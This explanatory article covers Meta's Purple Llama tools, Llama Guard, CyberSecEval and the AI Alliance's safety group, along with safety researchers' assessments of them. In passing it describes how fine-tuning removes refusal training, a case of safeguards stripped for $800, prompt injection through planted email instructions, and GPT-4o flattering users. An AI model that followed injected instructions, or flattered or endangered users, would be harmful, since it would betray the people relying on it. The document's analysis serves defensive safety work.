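# Safety toolkits and coalitions from open-weight AI developers, and how safety researchers judged them

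## What a safeguard is, and what changes when model weights are released

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Since 2023, some of the companies that publish such models, Meta first among them, have also published free safety tools and formed coalitions to show that openness and safeguards can coexist. The main cases are Purple Llama, a set of tools Meta launched in December 2023; the safety working group of the AI Alliance, a coalition formed the same month; and the Open Secure AI Alliance of July 2026. A safeguard here means any measure, inside the model or around it, meant to keep the model from helping someone cause harm. Much of the argument between these companies and safety researchers stems from the fact that anyone who has a model's parameters can switch its safeguards off or train them away.

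### How a model learns to refuse

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a modest amount of code. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defines weights as the values that specify how a model transforms an input into an output. It puts the computing cost of producing a leading model at $10 million to $100 million in 2023. Copying the weights, however, costs almost nothing, and the files usually take up less than 256 gigabytes. Anyone with the weights, the code for the model's structure and adequate hardware can run the model.

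Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023 in versions of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, is a convenient example because Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) described its training in detail in *Llama 2*. Meta first pretrained the model to predict the next word across two trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of public text. A model that has only been pretrained has not been trained to refuse requests. Meta then trained Llama 2 further on sample conversations and human ratings. Training an already trained model on new data is called fine-tuning. The developer runs new examples through the model, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

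Refusal training is fine-tuning aimed at harmful requests. Meta's annotators wrote prompts designed to provoke a bad answer, then wrote the safe answer the model should have given. After a few thousand of these demonstrations, Meta had annotators pick the safest of several answers to a prompt instead. It trained a separate "reward model" to predict their choices, then tuned the chat model to score well on it. In an example from Touvron and colleagues, an early version asked to write a scam email requesting $10,000 produced a plausible plea from a robbed traveller, while the later version refused and called such emails unethical. The training also made the model somewhat less useful, because it refused some harmless requests. It wrongly refused about 0.05% of requests in Meta's ordinary tests, and a much larger share of 210 prompts that only looked dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe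 for "Christmas Crack".

Refusal is a learned behaviour stored in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the same kind of training that Meta used to put it there. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make this onerous. Meta also released a pretrained version of Llama 2 without the refusal training, so that version had no refusal training to undo. Meta advised users to add their own protections before building on it.

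A guard model is a separate model that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, so that an application can block the unsafe ones. It does not change the main model's weights, so it has no effect unless the application's developer chooses to run it.

### Four layers, and who controls them

Companies that run AI services use several layers of protection because any one of them can fail. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the security term "defence-in-depth" for this. It also cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time within ten attempts. An open-weight model should therefore be compared with a closed service whose defences are imperfect. When someone downloads the model, control of the defences passes from the developer to them.

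| Layer | Who can switch it off when a company hosts the model | Who can switch it off after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The company; users can only try to get round it with clever prompts | Anyone with the skill and hardware to fine-tune the model |
| Input and output filters | The company | Whoever runs the model, simply by not installing them |
| Monitoring and account bans | The company | There is nothing to switch off: the developer sees no traffic and controls no accounts |
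| Licence terms | The company, which can enforce them by closing an account | Nobody can cancel them alone, but anyone can ignore them, and the developer must first find out |

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The company can then inspect the training data, as Seger and colleagues point out, and it can refuse the job. Nobody inspects fine-tuning done on a private machine. The skill required is also modest. They estimate that a graduate-level machine learning course would be enough, though experience helps when something goes wrong.

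Filters are even easier to remove. Casper and colleagues think they are very valuable to release alongside a model but trivial for a user to disable. Their agenda for open-weight safety research therefore excludes filters and covers only safeguards that a user cannot trivially remove.

Monitoring is the layer that disappears altogether when model weights are released. A company that hosts its model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse, ban accounts and withdraw a bad model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which Casper and colleagues found had over 3 million downloads a month. It could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would still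 work.

Licence terms still apply after a model is downloaded, but they are hard to enforce. Meta's licence for Llama 2 includes an acceptable use policy that forbids certain uses, and it makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether a use is appropriate. Breaches are hard to trace, and someone planning serious harm is unlikely to worry about breaking a contract. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* (November 2024) found no public case of Meta enforcing its policies.

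In an intermediate case, a cloud company hosts an open-weight model and sells access to it. The company has all the powers in the table's middle column for customers who use its copy. This arrangement was an important part of Meta's defence of its releases, discussed below.

### Three kinds of user

The table doesn't distinguish between the people who download a model, which makes it too crude for judging a safety tool. The first group to distinguish is deployers, meaning people or companies that build a product or service on a released model, who want their product to be safe. They have good reason to keep the refusal training and install filters, but mostly lack time and expertise. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023) gives the example of a personnel department's chatbot, which should presumably avoid descriptions of body parts that a medical chatbot needs. The model's developer can't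 set one rule that suits both. Free tools and good instructions help these deployers a great deal.

Other deployers download the model, connect it to a product and ship it without adding safeguards. Only the safeguards that work by default protect their customers, which includes refusal training but not optional filters. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning for benign purposes brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been relatively safe, so a deployer who trains a model on the company's own documents may weaken its refusals without noticing.

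Other users want to cause harm and will remove any safeguard in their way. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A free guard model can help careful deployers, but it does not stop malicious users because they can choose not to install it. Much of the later disagreement arose because people had different users in mind.

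### 2023: a leak, a letter and Llama 2

Meta announced its first LLaMA model on 24 February 2023. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered the model under a noncommercial licence to researchers whom it would approve case by case, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Protection therefore depended on the licence and on Meta's choice of recipients. It failed within days, when the full model appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported on 8 March that the leak had intensified the dispute between advocates of open and closed research, and that Meta would continue with open research despite the leak.

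Three months later, on 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on the U.S. Senate's subcommittee for privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They complained of LLaMA's "seemingly minimal protections", noting that it wrote a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused the same request. The comparison was a little unfair, because ChatGPT was a finished consumer product and LLaMA was a raw research model that Meta expected others to adapt, but the raw model was what the public now had. The senators conceded that open models help outsiders find and fix flaws and help prevent a few large companies from dominating the field. They asked what risk assessment Meta had done, whether it had considered giving researchers access through its own servers instead, and whether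 it had any rule for when a model was too capable to release.

Supporters of open-source software took the letter as a threat. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank, argued in *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* that open source was an easy target because officials see it as hard to control and sellers of closed software see it as competition. VentureBeat noted that three weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had appeared before the same subcommittee and agreed with calls for a new AI regulator. Before the end of June, VentureBeat reported in *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* that Meta was preparing a wider release.

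That release was Llama 2, on 18 July, free for research and for most commercial use. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, a condition that Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, described as a way to freeze out competitors. Meta had done far more on safety than in February. It released the chat version with refusal training, and it held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to "red team" that model sufficiently, meaning to have testers attack it to find flaws.

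Meta released Llama 2 with a *Responsible Use Guide* (2023), a booklet of about twenty pages for deployers. It advised them to write a content policy, fine-tune the model to fit it, filter inputs and outputs, and give users a way to report problems. Meta recommended filters because, it admitted, safeguards trained into a model would not work perfectly and people might subvert them. Deployers were responsible for all of this. New America's reviewer found that Meta was placing "a huge amount of trust" in these developers, and that the guide was not specific enough to help even the well-meaning ones as much as it should. The guide's advice on filters was especially thin. It referred deployers to Microsoft's content-filtering service, a public list of offensive words and some older recipes for safer chatbots, and Meta offered no guard model made for Llama 2.

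Safety researchers worried less about Llama 2 itself than about where releasing model weights would lead. Seger and colleagues, whose lead author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote that the models of 2023 arguably lacked the capability needed for the most extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons or with attacks on critical infrastructure, but they expected later models to have it. A developer that released such a model could not prevent people from removing its safeguards or training in new dangerous abilities, and could not recall it afterwards. Seger and colleagues recommended that developers assess the risks a model could pose if a malicious user modified it, and that governments enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough, through licensing or liability law if necessary. Models have since moved closer to that level of capability. Casper and colleagues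 observe that by late 2025 closed developers were reporting that their models approached critical risk thresholds, and the best open-weight models were estimated to be only 6 to 12 months behind.

*Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)*, a call by campaigners for a demonstration at Meta's San Francisco office, described the company's existing models as "fundamentally unsafe". This was a stronger claim than Seger and colleagues had made, and the harm visible in 2023 did not really support it. The demand that Meta stop releasing weights rested on the same reasoning, that safeguards can be removed and released weights cannot be recalled.

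At a closed forum for senators on 13 September, Zuckerberg listed the safeguards that Meta built into its models and added that "safety-minded cloud providers" put further filters on the systems that "most people will actually use" (*Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, 2023). This is a reasonable claim about ordinary customers, but it leaves out anyone who runs the model without a cloud provider. He also argued that open-source software is generally safer because more people can inspect it and share repairs. Seger and colleagues accept this for conventional software but doubt that it applies to AI models, because flaws in a model are slow to find and hard to fix, nobody can make users install the corrected version, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one.

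At the same meeting, according to the Press Herald, the technology critic Tristan Harris said his team had stripped Llama 2's safety controls for $800 and obtained instructions for a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find those on the internet. This was an early appeal to marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Harris's result shows that the controls could be removed cheaply, but not whether the instructions were any good. Testing Zuckerberg's reply would require comparing the model's help with a search engine's.

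By the autumn governments were close to acting. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and the next day Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published an open letter whose signatories called for openness as a route to safety. For the British government's AI Safety Summit, Meta prepared a statement of its policies that relied on Llama 2's safety tuning, its red teaming and the guide. Meta also had money at stake, if the senators were right that its chief AI scientist considered open models key to its commercial success. It therefore had good reason to offer something more tangible than advice, and the guide had left a gap by urging deployers to install filters while providing few tools for doing so.

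## December 2023: Meta's Purple Llama and the first Llama Guard

Meta started to fill that gap on 7 December 2023 with Purple Llama, an "umbrella project" for free safety tools and tests. The first release introduced Llama Guard, the guard model that Llama 2 had lacked, and a benchmark called CyberSecEval. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a method of scoring the answers, and this one measures how often a model writes insecure code and how often it agrees to help with cyberattacks. Meta presented both as ways to follow the advice in its *Responsible Use Guide*.

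### The announcement

The "purple" in Purple Llama combines red and blue, after the red teams that attack a system and the blue teams that defend it in computer security. In *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023), written for the general public, Meta argued that generative AI needs both kinds of work.

Meta aimed the project at deployers. It wrote in *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), a longer version for developers, that it wanted to "level the playing field" for people building products responsibly and to create a "center of mass for open trust and safety". People had downloaded Llama models more than 100 million times by then, and Meta argued that shared safety work would build trust in the developers using them. It also tied CyberSecEval to the White House commitments, voluntary safety promises Meta had made in July 2023.

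The announcement named twenty partners and promised "many more". The twenty included the chip makers AMD, Intel and Nvidia, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the newly formed AI Alliance. Few had a specific job. The clearest exceptions were organisations that run public tests of models, such as Papers With Code and Stanford's HELM project, which were adding the new benchmark to their collections. The cloud companies could have made the most practical difference by putting a filter in front of every model they host, but Meta did not say that any had agreed to do this.

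Meta promised permissive licences for everything in the project. According to *Purple Llama*, Meta's project page for programmers, the benchmark came under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the code. Llama Guard came under the same licence as Llama 2, so deployers could use it commercially but had to accept the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which prohibits using the model for violence, terrorism or other illegal activity.

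### How Llama Guard works

Before Purple Llama, a deployer who wanted a ready-made filter could use an online moderation service from Google, OpenAI or Microsoft. These services score text for hate, violence and similar content. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) listed several drawbacks. Each service enforced one fixed policy, used small models and was available only over the internet, and deployers could not retrain it. The services also did not distinguish a user's message from a chatbot's answer, although users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly supply it.

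Inan and colleagues instead turned a language model into a filter. They chose the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the smallest of the three, because it was the cheapest to run. They fine-tuned it to read a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, then write "safe" or "unsafe".

Meta wrote six categories for Llama Guard. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes what a chatbot should not do in each category and what it can still do. The last column below gives the number of user messages in each category in Meta's labelled data.

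| Category | Unsafe | Still allowed | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1: Violence and hate | Helping to plan violence; slurs and demeaning remarks | Discussing hate or historical violence | 1,750 |
| O2: Sexual content | Erotic conversation | Sex education and sexual health | 283 |
| O3: Criminal planning | Helping with theft, kidnapping or financial crime | Explaining how crimes happen, without a usable plan | 3,915 |
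| O4: Guns and illegal weapons | Helping with weapons crimes | Arguments for and against owning guns | 166 |
| O5: Controlled substances | Helping people traffic or use drugs, tobacco or alcohol | General facts, such as a drug's effects | 566 |
| O6: Self-harm | Encouraging self-harm or giving methods | Statistics, and pointing people to health services | 89 |

The other 7,228 messages were safe. Meta offered the list of categories as a sample and noted that it did not necessarily match the company's internal policies. Some of the list is strict. When a user hints at wanting to self-harm, any answer that doesn't point to health resources counts as unsafe, even if it is entirely supportive. The coverage of weapons is much thinner. Safety researchers such as Seger and colleagues were particularly worried about help with biological weapons, which Inan and colleagues placed under "guns and illegal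 weapons", the second-smallest category. The category description given to the model covers firearms and "illegal weapons" but does not mention biological or chemical weapons.

For training data, Inan and colleagues started with a public set of conversations that the AI company Anthropic had collected to study harmful answers, and kept only the user's first message from each. One of Meta's own Llama models then wrote new answers, some cooperative and some refusals. Meta's in-house red team labelled each message and each answer as safe or unsafe and assigned it a category. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, three-quarters of them for training and the rest for testing. The labels include 678 more unsafe answers than unsafe messages, so at least 678 messages labelled safe received an unsafe answer, which a filter on user messages alone would have missed.

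Meta also wanted the model to follow whatever list of categories it was given, not memorise these six. So in some training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted some of the categories that the message did not violate. In others, they deleted every category it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. Training took 500 steps on a single machine with eight graphics processors, which is tiny by the standards of language models.

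#### Two messages, step by step

To check a message, an application pastes it into a template that states whether Llama Guard should assess the user or the chatbot, lists the categories, gives the conversation so far, and specifies the form of the answer. Llama Guard then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a second line with the codes of the violated categories. The application's own code has to determine whether to block the message, show a warning or call a human.

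Meta's model card for Llama Guard gives the example of a user who has forgotten how to "kill a process" in Linux, which means to stop a running program. A crude list of banned words might block this harmless question because it contains "kill". With Llama Guard, the application first submits the user's message alone and, if the verdict is "safe", passes it to the main model. The main model answers that there is a command for this. The application then submits the whole exchange so that Llama Guard can judge the answer. The model card lists that verdict as "safe", so the user gets the answer.

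The request from Llama 2's training for a scam email asking for $10,000 should get the output "unsafe" followed by "O3", because financial crime falls under criminal planning. Inan and colleagues did not report a verdict on that message. An application that checks messages would block the request before it reached the main model. If Llama Guard missed it, the application could still catch the scam when it checked the model's answer. A finished scam email should get the verdict "unsafe", while a refusal should get "safe" even though the request was unsafe.

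Deployers can get a numerical score from Llama Guard as well as a verdict. A language model writes text by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. Llama Guard's first token is meant to be "safe" or "unsafe", so the probability of "unsafe" at that point can serve as the score. If a message scores 0.3, a deployer with a threshold of 0.5 would let it through, while a deployer running a homework helper for children might set the threshold at 0.2 and block it. The lower threshold would catch more harmful messages but also block more harmless ones.

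#### Changing the categories

Because the categories are part of the text that Llama Guard reads, a deployer can edit them without retraining the model. The deployer of a medical chatbot could drop or rewrite the category on sexual content, for instance. Deployers can also supply new category names, add descriptions, or include two to four examples for each category. This partly answers the complaint that no single rule suits every product. Deployers can also try narrower rules, such as New America's suggestion that a chatbot for prospective students should turn away any question that isn't about colleges. However, Meta trained Llama Guard to recognise harm, and Inan and colleagues did not test it on rules of that sort.

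Meta also tested Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories, on OpenAI's test messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 with examples added. OpenAI's own service scored 0.856. Changing the categories improved the score only slightly, probably because the two lists overlap a good deal. That overlap makes the test rather weak evidence that Llama Guard would follow a very different policy.

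Llama Guard also improved with further training. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned it on ToxicChat, a public set of about 10,000 samples from real conversations between users and chatbots. With a fifth of the training data, it did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 trained on all of it. A deployer with a modest number of labelled examples could therefore get a usable custom filter.

### How well it worked in 2023

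Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective on the held-back quarter of Meta's data, OpenAI's 1,680 test messages, and ToxicChat. They scored each filter by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe messages that are flagged. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall and usually reduces precision. The curve plots the two against each other at every threshold, and the area under it summarizes the filter's performance in a single number. A perfect filter scores 1, and random guessing scores about the proportion of unsafe messages in the test, which was roughly 0.48 for the user messages in Meta's data.

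| Filter | Meta's data, messages | Meta's data, answers | OpenAI's test set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's service | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's big lead on Meta's data overstates its advantage, because Meta's staff had labelled that data with Meta's categories, some of which the rival services lacked. For guns and illegal weapons, Llama Guard scored 0.798 on user messages and OpenAI's service scored 0.035, mostly because OpenAI's service had no such category. Meta conceded in the model card that the comparisons were "not exactly apples-to-apples". The other two test sets are better evidence. Llama Guard nearly matched OpenAI's service on OpenAI's own test set, and it beat both rivals on ToxicChat, which none of the three had trained on. But its ToxicChat score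 was mediocre, and of the three test sets, ToxicChat had the messages most like those a deployer would receive.

The paper's appendix is more useful to a deployer, who has to choose one threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, Llama Guard caught 86% of the unsafe messages in Meta's data, and 88% of its flags were correct. Microsoft's service, which Meta's guide had recommended that summer, caught about half. OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, caught 95%, but more than a quarter of its flags were false alarms. Llama Guard was a good filter for its time and price, but it missed about one in seven unsafe messages even on data that closely resembled its training data. Some of the figures for single categories are also uncertain, since the self-harm test, for example, contained only about two dozen messages.

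Inan and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. All of the fine-tuning data was in English, so they did not guarantee Llama Guard's performance in other languages. They warned that a user might put instructions in a message to change Llama Guard's verdict, but they did not measure how often this worked. The filter also adds computation. A deployer using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as a chatbot would have to run a second model of the same size twice per exchange, once to check the user's message and once to check the reply.

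These results are from 2023, and newer guard models have since outperformed the first Llama Guard. At the time, though, it gave small deployers a filter they could download, run on their own machines and adapt, which no service in the comparison allowed.

### CyberSecEval

The second tool is a set of tests and doesn't block anything. *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) uses it to measure two security problems with models that write code. A model can suggest insecure code to an honest programmer, and it can help a dishonest one attack somebody else's computer. The researchers ran the tests on seven models from three families: Llama 2, Code Llama (a version of Llama 2 with further training on code) and OpenAI's GPT models.

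#### Insecure code

Insecure AI-generated code was already a practical concern. Bhatt and colleagues cite GitHub's figure that its coding assistant, Copilot, generated 46% of the code on its platform, and an earlier study that found vulnerabilities in 40% of a model's code suggestions.

To build the test, Meta's researchers wrote 189 rules that recognise 50 kinds of insecure practice in eight programming languages, and used them to search a large body of open-source software. One such practice is calling "strcpy", a C function that copies text without checking whether there is room for it, so a long input can overwrite other data. The researchers turned the insecure passages they found into two kinds of test case. In the autocomplete version, the model is given the ten lines before the insecure passage and has to continue the code. In the instruction version, another language model turns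 the passage into a request in plain English, and the model under test writes code to meet it. The same rules then check the new code. The score is the share of all cases in which they detect no insecure practice.

On average, the seven models produced insecure code in 30% of cases. Bhatt and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 96% of the passages their rules flagged were insecure, but that the rules missed about a fifth of the insecure passages. The true rate on these cases was therefore probably higher, perhaps 36%. Neither figure can be applied to programming in general, because every test case came from a place where a human programmer had already written something insecure.

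Meta found that models with greater coding ability suggested insecure code more often. Bhatt and colleagues speculated that a model which learns more from its training data also learns more of the insecure practices in it. This is plausible, since much public code is insecure, but their evidence is weaker than it seems. They measured the quality of a model's code by how closely it matched the original code, which contained the insecure practice. A model that reproduced the original faithfully would tend to look both more skilled and less secure. The individual results also fit the claim poorly. Code Llama's 34-billion-parameter instruction model, which they called the most capable coding model they tested, failed 25% of the cases, below the average of 30%.

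#### Help with cyberattacks

For the second problem, security professionals at Meta wrote sentence fragments about ten categories of attack technique from ATT&CK, a standard catalogue maintained by the research organisation MITRE. A program combined the fragments into requests, and a Llama 2 chat model rewrote the requests to make them more varied. The test has 1,000 requests, 100 for each category.

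Each model answered every request three times. A program searched each answer for common refusal phrases, and if it found none, two of Meta's models assessed the answer. One described what the answer would mean for an attack, and the other classified it as helpful to an attacker or not. Bhatt and colleagues checked this method by reading 465 answers themselves. Of the answers the method had marked as helpful to an attacker, 94% were, and it had caught 84% of all the helpful ones.

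The models complied with 53% of the requests on average. Code Llama complied more often than Llama 2, and Bhatt and colleagues attributed this to its greater coding ability and possibly to less safety training. The models complied less often when a request was plainly about breaking into a computer or hiding there than when the task was ambiguous, such as finding the machines on a network, which administrators also do for good reasons.

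The benchmark measured models' willingness to comply much better than it measured how dangerous their answers were, so the 53% rate doesn't mean that half of these requests gave an attacker something new. In some of the published examples, the user claims to be a researcher or a security tester and asks for a benign demonstration, so a model that complies is not always ignoring an obvious sign of bad intent. Bhatt and colleagues also gave the models only one turn per request and did not test whether anyone could combine the answers into a working attack. Meta tested the danger more directly with Llama 3 in 2024.

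Still, it was useful that Meta published poor results for its own models and gave anyone the means to check them. A deployer can run the tests before and after fine-tuning a model on its own code to see whether the model's refusals have weakened. In the announcement, Meta also said it believed the tools would make models less helpful to "cyber adversaries". A benchmark can do that only if a developer acts on the results, which an adversary who has downloaded the model has no reason to do.

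### First reactions

Early coverage was mild. Joseph Spisak, Meta's director of product management for generative AI, told Axios that there was "no real ground truth" in evaluating these models and that the field needed a community to set standards (*Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models*, 2023). This was a modest way to present a product launch, and the variation in Llama Guard's test scores supports his point about evaluation. Axios also recalled that critics thought the *Responsible Use Guide* did too little to address misuse of an open model after its release.

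Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, called the release "a good first step" and wanted "a lot more", according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta announces Purple Llama initiative to promote responsible and safe generative AI* (2023). He noted that Meta had published its tools before the AI Alliance had settled its team, and that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were working with Meta on Purple Llama but had stayed out of the Alliance.

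The sharpest criticism came the next day from the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023). He found Llama Guard interesting as an open alternative to OpenAI's moderation service, but thought Meta had neglected the most important security problem, prompt injection.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read as part of its work. For example, a stranger might email a person whose assistant has access to their inbox, and include an order to forward their private correspondence. The model may follow the order, harming a user who did nothing wrong, because it receives the user's instructions and the stranger's text in the same form and can't reliably tell them apart.

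Willison complained that Meta mentioned prompt injection only once, in the *Responsible Use Guide*, and got it wrong. The 2023 guide supports his complaint. In a passage about attacks on privacy, Meta described prompt injections as "attempts to circumvent content restrictions to produce particular outputs", which is closer to a description of jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to produce something it should refuse. The difference matters to deployers because a filter for harmful content is a reasonable defence against jailbreaking but a poor one against prompt injection. An injected request to forward some emails, for example, contains no violence, sex, drugs or weapons, and Meta did not design Llama Guard's categories to catch it.

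Willison's count was slightly unfair, because Inan and colleagues had also mentioned prompt injection, warning that it might alter or bypass Llama Guard itself. That hardly weakens his complaint, since Meta's new defence was exposed to an attack for which Purple Llama offered no remedy. Willison guessed that Meta had said so little because its researchers, like everyone else, had "no idea how to fix it yet". Meta added tests for prompt injection to the second version of CyberSecEval in 2024, and by July of that year it was offering Prompt Guard, a separate tool against such attacks (Meta, 2024).

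### What Meta said about people who remove the tools

Meta promised tools to "help developers" and recommended, but did not require, filtering all inputs and outputs. Neither version of the announcement discusses people who download a model and leave out Llama Guard, or who train away the main model's refusals, and Meta did not claim that Purple Llama would stop them.

The White House commitments that Meta cited touched on the problem. The companies had promised to work towards sharing information about "attempts to circumvent safeguards", as Meta noted before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Purple Llama included no system for this. The closest thing was an email address in the 2023 guide for reporting breaches of the acceptable use policy, which relied on people noticing breaches and choosing to report them.

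Inan and colleagues did consider misuse of Llama Guard itself. A guard model is a language model, so anyone can prompt it to write ordinary text. Since Meta had trained Llama Guard to classify messages and not to hold a safe conversation, it might produce harmful text when used as a chatbot. Outside testers hired by Meta found no risks beyond those of the pretrained Llama 2 of the same size, which was already public. This comparison was sensible, and another appeal to marginal risk, but it did not address the larger question of what people could do with the main models once they had removed the refusals.

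Llama Guard did offer a new safeguard to deployers who had unintentionally weakened a model's refusals through fine-tuning. Its checks on messages and answers do not depend on those refusals, so they would keep working as before.

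## From December 2023: the AI Alliance and its safety working group

Two days before it launched Purple Llama, Meta joined IBM in founding the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and research bodies that promotes open development of AI. Like Purple Llama, the Alliance offered deployers free safety tools. It also lobbied governments on behalf of open models.

### The founding

The AI Alliance started on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 members. They included the chip makers AMD and Intel, the computer companies Dell and Oracle, the open-model companies Hugging Face and Stability AI, NASA, the European physics laboratory CERN, and nearly twenty universities. As ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* pointed out, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out. All but Amazon already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an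 industry group for the safety of the most advanced models.

Each camp had commercial reasons for its position. In *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023), Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, accused IBM's rivals of "a classic regulatory capture approach", meaning that they stirred up fear of open models to win rules that favoured themselves. In TechTarget's *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance to promote open AI*, Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, offered a "cynical" reading of Meta's motives, which was that Meta had missed its chance to lead in AI and was getting others to sign up with it. Both suspicions are plausible, but neither helps to settle whether open models are safe.

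The Alliance's first stated aim was to develop benchmarks and safety tools, including a "catalog of vetted safety, security and trust tools". It also planned to support open models, improve the software that runs AI on different chips, teach AI skills, and inform policymakers. Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, told TechTarget that for AI to be "safe and trusted, it needs to be open". In the launch statement, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, made the weaker claim that sharing tools and knowledge could help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not".

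IBM's claim depends on what "open" means, which the Alliance had not decided. Sriram Raghavan, a vice president of IBM Research, told Lazzaro (2023) in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate* that a working group would look at different levels of openness. If openness makes AI safer because outsiders can inspect it, it matters what they can inspect. Meta had published Llama 2's weights but not its training data, and Lazzaro cited researchers who called the company's open-source claim "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". Even if a model were fully documented, users could remove its safeguards.

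The Alliance offered little on that point. Axios' *Open source AI fights back* (2023) reported that it had no governing board yet and was relying on deployment guidance from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founding member, to keep open models away from "bad actors". Such guidance can influence developers before release but can't restrict what users do with a model afterwards.

### How the safety group worked

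Annunziata said that safety and trust would be the Alliance's first focus and that a working group had already begun to meet. In early 2024 the Alliance formally announced this group and another for policy advocacy. The safety group was to publish guidance on tools, improve the tools themselves, and establish a "definitive set" of ways to test models and applications. This work would help deployers choose a model and check a product. It would do little about users who remove safeguards, although President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had named "the removal of safeguards within the model" as a security risk of open weights.

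The group was led by Joe Spisak of Meta, who had presented Purple Llama to the press, and Dean Wampler of IBM. The AI Alliance's *Trust & Safety Working Group* lists a half-hour meeting every second Thursday, or about 13 hours a year. Members presented their work to one another at the meetings, and the Alliance left them to run their own projects in between. By December 2024 the group had more than 230 participants from over 40 organisations, according to the AI Alliance. The organisations included Intel, Sony, Stanford, Columbia and EleutherAI, a non-profit that researches and publishes open models. With so many people and so little meeting time, the group was closer to a professional network than to a research laboratory.

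### Guides and evaluation tools

One of the group's first products was a "living guide" to trust and safety, which anyone can propose changes to. The AI Alliance's *Getting Started with AI Trust and Safety* describes it as an introduction for developers and managers new to the subject. The guide defines terms, recommends ways to build safety into an application and summarises other organisations' frameworks, such as the AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

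The guide also became a catalogue of tools, covering Meta's Llama Guard, IBM's guard model Granite Guardian, and AILuminate, a set of safety benchmarks from the non-profit MLCommons. All three came from Alliance members. The launch statement had promised "vetted" tools. Proper vetting would mean testing rival products against each other, which would have been awkward for a group whose leads worked for two of the makers. The guide is a sensible place for newcomers to start, but most of its value comes from work that members and others had done separately.

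In December 2024 the group began a larger project, the Trust and Safety Evaluation Initiative. The AI Alliance divided it into four parts:

- a taxonomy, or organised list, of the things worth testing in an AI system
- evaluators, the programs that test them
- leaderboards, which help users find and compare benchmarks
- a "reference stack", a package of existing open-source software for running the tests

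The initiative addressed the lack of widely used standards for evaluation suites. The AI Alliance's *The Evaluation Reference Stack* explains that there were many suites, and most needed their own tools as a result. The Alliance wanted a company building a healthcare chatbot, for instance, to be able to look up the general and medical risks, find benchmarks for them, download a ready-made configuration and run the tests on its own machines.

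The first leaderboard, Safety BAT, is a version of BenchBench, a program that checks how far benchmarks agree with each other. If two safety benchmarks rank the same models in nearly the same order, running both adds little information, and a deployer can save time and money by dropping one. However, two benchmarks can agree perfectly and still miss the same danger.

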